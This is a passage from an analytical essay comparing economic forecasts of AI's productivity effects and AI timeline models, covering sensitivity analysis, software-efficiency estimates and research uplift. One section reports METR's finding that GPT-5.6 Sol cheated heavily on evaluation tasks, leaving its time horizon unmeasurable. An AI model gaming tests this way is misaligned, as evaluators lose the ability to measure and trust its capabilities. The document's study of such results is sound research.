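Research raises A. A's growth rate is proportional to research effort divided by A^β, where β again sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. While people do the research, effort grows slowly. If A rose by 1% a year in the example above, growth would take more than half a century to go from 18% to 36%. If machines do the research, effort can grow with output, which grows with A. As long as effort grows faster than A^β, each year's improvement in technology is proportionally larger than the last. Acemoglu's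 formula doesn't include this feedback loop, so changing the values of exposure, profitability or cost saving can't create it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. The objection is fair for AI's total effect, but weaker for what the AI tools of 2024 would do in ten years.

GATE, Epoch's model, combines investment in computing power, automation of tasks, and a theory of growth in which technology depends on research effort. With its default settings, it projects that the world economy will be growing by 30% a year by 2035. Investment in the model is chosen by an imaginary planner who does whatever is best for the average household over its lifetime. This planner would have put about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, far more than was actually invested. The 30% is a model output rather than an overall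 view, since GATE's designers meant it for qualitative insights and its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't personally predict 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

A model can include research without predicting a growth explosion. Korinek and colleagues let AI speed up research, but physical tasks such as running experiments limit the speedup, which adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario. They regard this figure as a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such bottlenecks are so strong that output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

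Korinek and colleagues' paper is also useful because it keeps the model's structure fixed and changes only the inputs. With modest assumptions about how much work AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it helps, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. With extreme assumptions, it is 32% higher and the economy is growing by 15% a year. This 20-fold difference in the GDP gain comes entirely from the inputs. The paper comes from Anthropic's institute and doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

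### The studies side by side

| Study | Place | Period | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 10 years | TFP, level | 0.7% higher |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | US | To 2035 | GDP, level | 1.5% higher |
| *Miracle or Myth* | US | 10 years | TFP, annual rate | 0.25–0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | Developed countries | 10 years | TFP, annual rate | 0.68 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | US | 10 years | TFP, annual rate | Up to 0.9 points |
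| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | US, UK and similar | 10 years | Labour productivity, annual rate | 0.4–1.3 points |
| Korinek and colleagues | US | To 2030 | GDP, level | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline | Advanced economy | Full automation within 20 years | GDP, total annual growth | 18% |
| GATE | World | By 2035 | GDP, total annual growth | 30% |

The last two rows are total growth rates, although Cunningham lists them in a column headed "Annual Excess Growth". Comparing them with the other rows requires subtracting the 2% or 3% annual growth that would have happened anyway. The table has other mistakes. For example, it lists 2.5% for a Bank for International Settlements study whose assumption was 1.5 percentage points, according to Cunningham's own summary. The table is a good index to the studies, but anyone who needs a particular figure should check it against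 the original.

The Penn Wharton estimate also depends heavily on the period. It rises to nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, because adoption takes decades and the saving in labour costs grows from about 25% to 40%. Penn Wharton counts 40% of GDP as exposed, double Acemoglu's share, but uses the same 23% for profitability.

### What researchers have measured since

The saving per task is now the input with the best evidence. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* reports an average improvement of 37% across seven experimental or quasi-experimental studies from the US, Europe and Asia. Using 37% in both calculations raises Acemoglu's ten-year gain to almost 1% and lowers Aghion and Bunel's to 6.3%, which is still about 6.6 times as large.

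Even this number is less precise than it looks, because some of the studies measured time saved and others measured extra output. Taking 37% less time cuts labour cost by 37%, but producing 37% more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by only 27% (1 − 1/1.37 = 0.27), which happens to be Acemoglu's original figure.

Evidence on adoption is improving too. The 2024 OECD paper took as its starting point that fewer than 5% of US firms used AI. By August 2026 the share was 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The 5% and 22% figures may not be directly comparable. These surveys also can't replace the 23%, because they count a firm as an adopter whether it uses AI for one task or a hundred. The formula requires the share of exposed work, by value, for which firms find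 AI worth paying for, and Penn Wharton was still relying on the computer vision study for that in September 2025.

On automated research, AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that US patents per researcher showed no obvious upturn. METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic concerns AI research, a small part of the research that drives the wider economy.

### Verschuere and Cameron's explanation

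In a 2026 working paper, which they summarise on ProMarket, Verschuere and Cameron of the trading firm Liminal Capital give their own explanation for the wide spread of forecasts. They blame economists for estimating growth, jobs and prices in separate models, and for focusing on what AI can do now instead of how fast it will spread and how much of each job it can eventually reach.

Separate models might explain why a growth forecast clashes with a jobs forecast, but not why growth forecasts differ from each other a hundredfold. The complaint about adoption is also overstated, since the OECD and Penn Wharton studies both model how AI spreads. Verschuere and Cameron's point about AI's eventual reach is stronger, as reach is the largest item in the comparison of Acemoglu with Aghion and Bunel. But they don't calculate in their summary how much of the variation comes from either cause. Cunningham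 instead attributes the disagreement to different views of the pace of AI progress, and Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, attribute it mainly to different views of the economic effects of very capable AI.

Their own model starts from the share of each job's tasks that AI can complete from start to finish. They put this at about 12% in construction, 68% in information, technology and finance, and 75% in customer service. The work left to people limits the gain, so if a fifth of a job has to stay human, the job can be done at most five times faster. They then estimate how quickly firms supply the tools, reorganise around them and cut staff.

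Verschuere and Cameron forecast $1.5 trillion of extra US output within five years and $2 trillion in the longer term. US GDP is roughly $31 trillion, so the five-year figure is about 5%, or one percentage point a year, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate after the conversion to labour productivity. The model therefore adds another forecast to the middle of the range. It is little help in judging the high end, because it assumes that the limits on automation won't rise as AI improves, while Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios assume they will.

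Their most striking claim is that the most exposed sectors are already 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, which puts output $642 billion above its earlier trend. That is about 2% of GDP, more than Acemoglu expected from AI in a decade. But they attribute this departure from trend to AI, even though sectors such as technology and finance also went through a pandemic hiring boom and then a sharp rise in interest rates. A better test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms in the same sector that didn't.

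## Sensitivity analysis of timeline models

Economic studies like Acemoglu's multiply a few inputs together, so a reader can easily calculate how much each input contributes to the difference between two studies' estimates. This is harder with timeline models because their inputs affect one another. For example, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. To find out how much an input matters, a forecaster has to change it and run the model again. This method, called sensitivity analysis, helps people decide which assumptions are worth debating.

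### How the AI Futures model reaches a date

The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 has 33 parameters. In the model, an AI called the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute (computing power times software efficiency) reaches the level it requires. One part of the model estimates that level, and the rest estimates how fast effective compute grows.

The model derives the required level of effective compute from METR's time horizons. It matches each AI system's horizon with the effective compute available at its release, which turns a trend over time into a trend over effective compute. It then extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. That threshold is a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo has asked whether one month at 80% success would be enough or 100 years would be needed. Lifland's median was about 125 years, roughly the work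 a team of 25 does in five years.

The extension also depends on the "doubling difficulty growth factor" (g). At g = 1, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. Above 1, each doubling is harder than the last, and below 1, each is easier, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially. Lifland and Kokotajlo both prefer values below 1. They argue that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential trend never reaches.

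The rest of the model is a loop:

1. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve starts from the forecaster's estimate of present uplift and reaches 100% at the Automated Coder's level.
2. Human coders move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. These tasks hold up the rest, because extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. Extra coders also bring diminishing returns, so having 100 times as many is about as good as having the original staff work 10 times faster.
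3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. More of one helps less and less without more of the other.
4. The number of experiments times the company's research taste gives its research effort. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. AI raises the company's average by replacing the people it outperforms.
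5. Research effort raises software efficiency, which becomes harder to improve as it grows. Multiplying it by the computing power used for training gives the new level of effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Computing power and the human workforce grow independently of the feedback loop. Forecasters project both growth rates and expect them to fall as chips, investment, energy or recruits run short.

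### Kwa's smaller model

Kwa wrote a summary of the AI Futures model, found it very complex, and then spent about 15 hours on a simpler one for METR. It has eight parameters and two equations. In the first, the growth rate of software efficiency (S) is research divided by S^β. The second gives the share of R&D tasks that AI can do (f), with C for computing power:

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all AI R&D tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows further. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

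Kwa's note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could do 25–50% of the work. The forecast does not use time horizons.

Kwa meant most of his simplifications to be conservative. For example, tasks in his model can't substitute for one another at all, so the human share of the work slows progress more than in the AI Futures model. One simplification favours earlier dates. In his model, unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even without more labour, whereas in the AI Futures model it wouldn't. He thinks this hardly affects the result, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

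### Changing one parameter at a time

The easiest way to test a model is to change one parameter and keep the others at their usual values. Kwa reports that changing g alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures model. The 2049 date assumes g = 1, so the range excludes values above 1, which make doublings harder and can delay the arrival indefinitely.

The result depends on how the other parameters are set, and the AI Futures Project's two lead forecasters prefer different settings for several of them. With Kokotajlo's settings, moving to g = 1 delays the Automated Coder by only five years, to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months, which fits the most recent data, moves the date to 2030.

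Two parameters interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and changing them separately can't reveal this. But the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. If each of 33 parameters has a low and a high value, there are 8.6 billion combinations. Testing one parameter at a time takes only 66 runs, but the other 32 parameters stay at their usual values in each run.

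Changing one parameter alone may also make no sense. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept the others fixed when he set g to 1. He thinks anyone who believes in steady exponential growth must mean something different by a long time horizon, and would need to reconsider how long a horizon an Automated Coder requires.

### Varying one while sampling the rest

For his own model, Kwa fixed one parameter at a series of values, sampled the others from their ranges each time, and graphed the median date against the fixed parameter. This method covers far more combinations, and its results don't depend on one set of usual values.

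Kwa found that β, which sets how quickly software becomes harder to improve, and 1/v, the slowness of automation, delay 99% automation the most. The other parameters had modest effects.

The model's forecast is sensitive to β because, once software efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, keeping up the same growth rate takes 8 times as much research if β is 0.3 and 1,000 times as much if β is 1. The forecast is similarly sensitive to automation speed, v. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 240-million-fold increase if it is 4.2. At the growth rate Kwa assumes for early 2026, 13-fold a year (2.6 for computing power times 5 for software), those increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. The times differ in the model because the growth rate changes, but the gap between them is still large.

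Whether research relies more on labour or on computing power makes little difference to the forecast, because both are growing fast. Automation multiplies the labour, and companies keep buying chips.

This method averages over all the other parameters, so a parameter that brings the date forward in half of the runs and delays it in the other half could produce a flat line and look unimportant. In Kwa's graphs, the median reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and it is 2034 if β is 0.9. He infers that both would have to be high for dates after 2036. That is plausible, but graphs of one parameter at a time also can't show how late the date becomes when both are high, which is the case that someone planning for slow progress most needs to see.

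### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based methods put a number on each parameter's importance. With Y for the date and X for a parameter:

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

(Here S is an index, not software efficiency.) E[Y|X] is the average date when X is fixed and all the other parameters vary. If X matters, this average changes a lot as X changes, and Var(E[Y|X]) measures how much. Dividing by the variance of all the dates gives the share of that variance that X explains by itself.

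The total-effect index adds the interactions:

S_T = 1 − Var(E[Y|every parameter except X]) / Var(Y)

Here the average is over X alone, with all other parameters fixed. Any variance that the other parameters together can't explain must involve X, either by itself or in combination with them. If S_T is much larger than S, X affects the output mainly through interactions.

These indices are the most informative of the three methods, but they depend on variance, which suits AI timelines poorly. Lifland's overall forecast gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after 2085. With a tail that long, the variance mostly reflects how late the latest dates are, which matters little to someone planning for the next five years. If some runs never reach the milestone, the variance is undefined. A forecaster can avoid both problems by replacing the date with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether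 the Automated Coder arrives before 2030.

The shares are also hard to interpret when parameters are correlated. The AI Futures Project deliberately correlated the parameters for progress in coding with those for progress in research taste, so the two sets share part of the variance, and no formula can determine which one is responsible for it.

### Why the growth factor matters so much

A simple calculation shows how g can move a date by two decades. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take:

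4 × (1 − g^n) / (1 − g) months

(If g is exactly 1, they take 4n months.) The AI Futures model applies g to effective compute instead of time, but the effect is similar as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate.

| g | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 26 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 12.0 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.1 | 13.2 months | 64 months | 229 months |

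Twenty doublings would turn a horizon of 15 minutes, about the best at 80% success in early 2025, into 131 years of full-time work, close to Lifland's requirement. The twentieth doubling would finish 16 years later with g = 1.1 than with g = 0.9, but the third would finish less than two and a half months later.

The early data therefore provide very little information about g. After a year, the horizon would be 10.5 times its starting value at g = 0.9, 8 times at g = 1 and 6.7 times at g = 1.1. Time horizons aren't measured precisely enough to tell these apart. Kokotajlo notes that the people who set the human times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set them for shorter ones, and that METR's curve-fitting method can give an AI a shorter horizon after it gets better at some of the tasks. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine g, and would prefer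 to use uplift.

METR's full series, which goes back to 2019 and covers many more than three doublings, doesn't settle the question either. The doubling time was about seven months over the whole period but closer to four in the most recent data. This drop could reflect a g below 1. It could also be a one-time change of pace, because in 2024 companies started to spend much more on reinforcement learning, training in which AI practises tasks and learns from the results. Kokotajlo leaned towards the second explanation in December 2025, because progress had also sped up on benchmarks where nobody expects faster-than-exponential growth.

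The same example shows how a parameter's importance depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose the first doubling takes either four or seven months, with equal probability, and g is either 0.9 or 1.1, also with equal probability. Ten doublings then take 26, 46, 64 or 112 months. The average is 36 months at g = 0.9 and 88 months at g = 1.1, and the variance of those two averages is 67% of the total variance. For other distances, the shares are:

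| Doublings needed | Explained by g | Explained by first doubling time | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 87% | 1% |
| 10 | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| 20 | 82% | 11% | 6% |

For ten doublings, the total-effect index is 72% for g and 33% for the first doubling time. The two indices add up to more than 100% because each includes the interaction between the two inputs.

Two people who disagree about AI systems in the next year or so should compare their estimates of the current doubling time. If they disagree about the Automated Coder, and one thinks it needs a horizon of decades, they should discuss g.

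### Ranges set by judgement

All these methods rank parameters by both how strongly the model responds to each one and how wide a range the forecaster gave it, so a ranking based on guessed ranges is also a guess.

In the ten-doubling example, halving the range of g to 0.95–1.05 cuts its share of the variance from 67% to 38% and raises the first doubling time's share from 28% to 59%. The two inputs switch rank, although nothing about AI or the model's equations has changed. A forecaster who was overconfident about g would conclude that it wasn't worth much further research.

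The original *AI 2027* model fixed the reduction in each doubling time at 10%, so a variance-based index for that parameter would have been zero, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland gave it a range in a later version.

The newer models rely on judgement too. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kwa describes his ranges as basically educated guesses, which he took from other timeline models and from asking around. He mentions that David Rein would have 1/v range from 2.1 to 4.2 instead of 1.5 to 4.2. Rein's range would make automation speed look somewhat less important and the forecast later.

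Reporting the value at which a conclusion changes helps readers who disagree with a model's parameter ranges. Kwa, for example, reports that 1/v has to exceed 3.6 before the median reaches 2036. Readers can use that figure even if they reject his range for 1/v, though it still depends on the ranges of the other seven parameters.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

Sensitivity analysis usually varies a model's numbers but not its structure. In June 2025, the computational physicist and blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mostly addresses the structure of the AI Futures Project's earlier model. That model's milestone was a superhuman coder.

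That model gave a probability of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, so all the doublings, however many, take no more than 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, regardless of its starting length or the length required for a superhuman coder. A Reddit user showed how odd this is by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave a median of 2035 and a most likely date in 2026.

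titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parameters, both grew faster than exponentially, and the difference in fit was negligible. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. No amount of care in estimating the parameters of either curve would have shown a forecaster how much depended on choosing between them.

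To show the range of possible structures, titotal drew six curves, each with a story about why it might be right. Two of the original forecasters gave different horizons for a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic thought it would need 1.5 months, and Eli Lifland thought it would need 10 years. The dates below are when each curve reaches those horizons.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
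|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal doesn't endorse any of these or consider them equally likely. Mid-2026 has now passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the two fastest curves, but the other four still disagree by many years.

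Another test ran part of the model backwards. The *AI 2027* model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and would do so more and more. titotal extended the model's equation back to 2022 and calculated that it implied AI had since made progress 66% faster. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. This check is useful because it requires no new data, only a comparison of the model with what its authors already believed.

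The authors rejected most of the criticism, but they admitted several mistakes and offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding them. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought some acceleration was plausible, especially at long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less extra skill than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

titotal had also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong conceptual or empirical support. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors answer that the future of AI is less well understood than the things physicists model, and that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone. They think intuition plus a model is better.

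That is a good reason to build and publish a model, but a less convincing defence of this model's dates. Even if doublings must eventually get easier, the argument doesn't establish when or by how much, and the dates depend on both. titotal instead recommended choosing plans that would work under very different timelines. Lifland said he basically agreed, but added that this is hard to do without at least a vague idea of how likely the various timelines are.

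The AI Futures Project's next model supports titotal's point about structure. With median parameters, it moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about one of those five years to new parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The other three come from structural changes to the model. Two of these come from a smaller speed-up of research before coding is fully automated, and one comes from including the computing power that experiments need.

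The speed-up is smaller partly because the authors corrected their unwitting assumption that software doesn't get harder to improve. Varying the old model's parameters could not have exposed this assumption, because none of them represented it.

A forecaster can include some of the uncertainty about model structure in a simulation by giving each structure a probability and drawing one at random for each run. The *AI 2027* model did this with its curves. But the method covers only structures the forecaster has thought of, and the probabilities are still a matter of judgement.

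### When a simplified copy agrees

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures model is "fairly robust to simplifications" because a much smaller model also gives a date in the early 2030s. This is decent evidence that the forecast doesn't depend much on the parts he removed. Someone who distrusts time horizons, or doubts that research taste is a separate skill, can leave those parts out and still get a similar forecast.

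Agreement between Kwa's model and the AI Futures model is much weaker evidence that their forecast is right than agreement between independent models would be. In both models, research makes software more efficient at a diminishing rate, and automation follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa chose his projection of computing power after 2030 to approximate the one in the AI Futures model, and he took many of his other inputs from earlier models. If computing power grows more slowly than both models assume, both forecast dates will be too early.

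The agreement may also be partly luck. Some of Kwa's changes delay the date and others bring it forward, so they could cancel out. The milestones also differ, since the Automated Coder only has to replace a company's coders, while Kwa's 99% milestone covers all AI R&D work.

Kwa says that any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He bases this on trying variations of the AI Futures model, so it is a reasonable summary of that family of models but not of every possible model. He has said that his overall view is more uncertain than his model.

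A better check would be a model that works differently. GATE, which gives a date of 2034, is somewhat independent because it bases the computing power needed for AGI on comparisons with the human brain instead of on time horizons. But it also multiplies computing power by software efficiency and relies on a similar theory of research. Revenue extrapolation is far cruder than Kwa's model but uses none of these methods. Its date of late 2031 is better corroboration because it could more easily have come out differently.

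## Estimating drivers that are not observed

Forecasters guess many of the ranges in their models, and more data of the usual kind would not always narrow them. A parameter is unidentified if several values fit the available data equally well, so a forecaster who picks one of them is relying on something other than the data.

Software efficiency is a good example. Researchers see what a model can do and estimate how much computing power went into training it, then credit software with whatever the computing power can't explain. To do this they need an equation that links the three. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two, written here with S for software efficiency and C for computing power:

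capability = S × C

capability = min(S, C) × C

In the first equation, better software always increases capability. The second is a deliberately extreme case in which better software helps only if there is enough computing power to use it. Suppose software (S) and computing power (C) both started at 1 and have tripled every year. Both equations then give a capability of C², which grows ninefold a year, so no one could tell from past models which equation is right. But if companies stopped adding computing power and kept improving software at the same rate, capability would keep tripling every year under the first equation and stop growing under the second.

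### The returns to software research

The returns to software research, usually written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

(The growth rates are logarithms of the yearly multiples. If efficiency grows ninefold a year and research input threefold, r is ln 9 / ln 3, or 2.)

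The value of r matters most once AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a company with a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research per month. But each doubling takes more research than the one before. At r = 1 it takes exactly twice as much, so the two effects cancel and doublings arrive at regular intervals. If r is above 1, the intervals shrink and progress accelerates without any new chips or people. If r is below 1, the intervals lengthen and progress slows.

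Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if r is 0.7, or 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if r is 3.

Published estimates of yearly gains in software efficiency include 3-fold, 6-fold, 16-fold and 60-fold. If research input triples each year, they imply these values of r:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Time for ten doublings after full automation |
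|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 4.0 months |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 2.9 months |
| 60-fold | 3.7 | 2.5 months |

The last column again assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that r stays constant, although r must eventually fall as software nears physical limits. Going from 3-fold to 6-fold makes far more difference than going from 16-fold to 60-fold.

### What the efficiency estimates measure

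The 3-fold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch. It covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and gives a 6-fold estimate. Two other methods in the paper give 10-fold and 20-fold.

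The 16-fold and 60-fold estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, Scher tracked how the least computing power that any model had needed to reach it fell over time. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is an average weighted by Scher's judgement of how much each score should count. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

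Scher's figures measure how quickly others catch up with a level already reached. That can be much easier than advancing the frontier, because the followers know the level is achievable and can train on the first model's output. To estimate r, we need to know how far extra research would advance the best models if computing power stayed the same. The values of 2.5 and 3.7 are therefore probably too high.

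Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and got 44-fold for the weighted average and still 16-fold for the median. Shah withdrew the claim but said he trusted the median more. He also pointed out that companies increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Both make catch-up look faster than it is. Their forecasts for the following year were close, at around 13-fold for Shah and 20-fold for Scher.

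Ho reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. With research input tripling each year, these figures give an r of 2.1, with a range from 0.6 to 3.6 that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

One bias in these estimates arises when a company uses a large model's output as training data for a small one, because researchers usually don't count the computing power used to train the large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the computing power.

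Another bias arises because some software improvements help more at larger scales. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company that only bought more chips would therefore appear to have improved its software. Both biases exaggerate what research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates miss improvements in post-training, the later stages of training, because companies publish little about it.

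Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates software progress at only about 1.6-fold a year, which would make r 0.4. The estimate holds data and model size fixed, so it leaves out much of what the other estimates count as software progress.

The denominator, growth in research input, is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues base the tripling on staff numbers at leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and on the world's stock of AI chips, which grew 3.3-fold. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending between staff and chips. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, r is 1.6 when research input doubles each year and 0.7 when it grows fivefold. The staff figures also cover 2022 to 2025, while the 3-fold efficiency estimate ends in 2023. If staff numbers grew more slowly in the earlier period, the efficiency estimate implies a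 higher r.

Eth and Davidson also give central values for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They guess 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole, because the studies don't cover some kinds of improvement, and reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed.

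Even a perfect measurement of r would not be enough to predict how much a sudden increase in research input would speed up progress at first. In models like Kwa's, r is λ/β, where the exponent λ sets how much extra research speeds up progress and the exponent β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. Setting both exponents to 1 gives the same r, and the same history of steady growth, as setting both to 0.3. But if automation suddenly multiplied research input by ten, progress would at first become ten times as fast if both exponents were 1 and only twice as fast if both were 0.3.

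### Research uplift

Researchers usually measure uplift by asking people how much AI speeds up their work. The highest recent figure is the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026. A METR survey of technical workers, published in May, found a 1.4- to 2-fold speedup. People may misjudge how long a job would have taken without AI, and they may be thinking of the jobs where it helps most. A company that publishes its own staff's answers also has a commercial interest in a high number.

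Researchers can also count output instead of asking people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But AI can write long code as easily as short code, so eight times as many lines may not be eight times as useful.

Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa tried to allow for difficulty in a measure listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. They counted the days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort. These rose from about 2% of working days to about 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. This is good evidence that uplift is growing, but it doesn't show how large the uplift is, since very difficult contributions are only part of the work.

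Uplift for staff is also larger than the resulting speed-up in research, because research still has to wait for computing power. Kwa estimates the speed-up by raising uplift to a power between 0.1 and 0.3. A fourfold uplift then makes research 1.15 to 1.5 times as productive, and a 12-fold uplift 1.3 to 2.1 times.

### Computing power and researchers

If AI researchers become plentiful while chips stay scarce, the pace of research depends on how well one can substitute for the other. The standard equation, with L for labour and C for computing power, is:

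research = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two halves are weights, set equal here for simplicity. When ρ is close to 0, more labour always helps, although by less each time. When ρ is negative, a shortage of computing power eventually stops further labour from helping at all. According to METR, the AI Futures model has a median ρ of −0.15, with a plausible range that includes zero. Here is what three values of ρ imply when labour grows and computing power doesn't:

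| ρ | 3 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times the research | 10 | 1,000 |
| −0.15 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 46 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The results are almost the same at three times the labour, and the historical data don't go much beyond that because staff and chips have grown at similar rates.

One proxy is how companies change their mix of staff and chips when relative prices change. Whitfill and Wu used it in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The main problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how large an experiment has to be. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, a given stock of chips can run fewer of them each year, and computing power is scarcer than it appears from the totals.

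Kwa thinks this makes little difference to his forecast, but it matters much more for what happens after full automation.

### The capability that real work requires

Forecasters also need to know how capable an AI must be to take over real research. Time horizons are the usual proxy for capability, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 showed how fragile they can be. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how it treated the attempts. R&D World, a trade magazine, gives the three horizons:

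| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures underestimates the model's time horizon if it could have done some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them removes data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

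An accurate horizon would still leave out much of what makes real research hard. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where a program can check the answer, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. A benchmark with many optimisation problems will make AI look closer to replacing researchers than it is.

METR suggests that researchers could instead study records of people using AI at work, give older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones, or list what companies automate each year. These methods would show how quickly automation grows as models improve, which a single time horizon or uplift study cannot show.

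### Kwa and Lifland on what uplift can tell us

Lifland doubted Kwa's claim that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of plausible timelines much more than time horizons could, and they debated it in the comments on Kwa's note.

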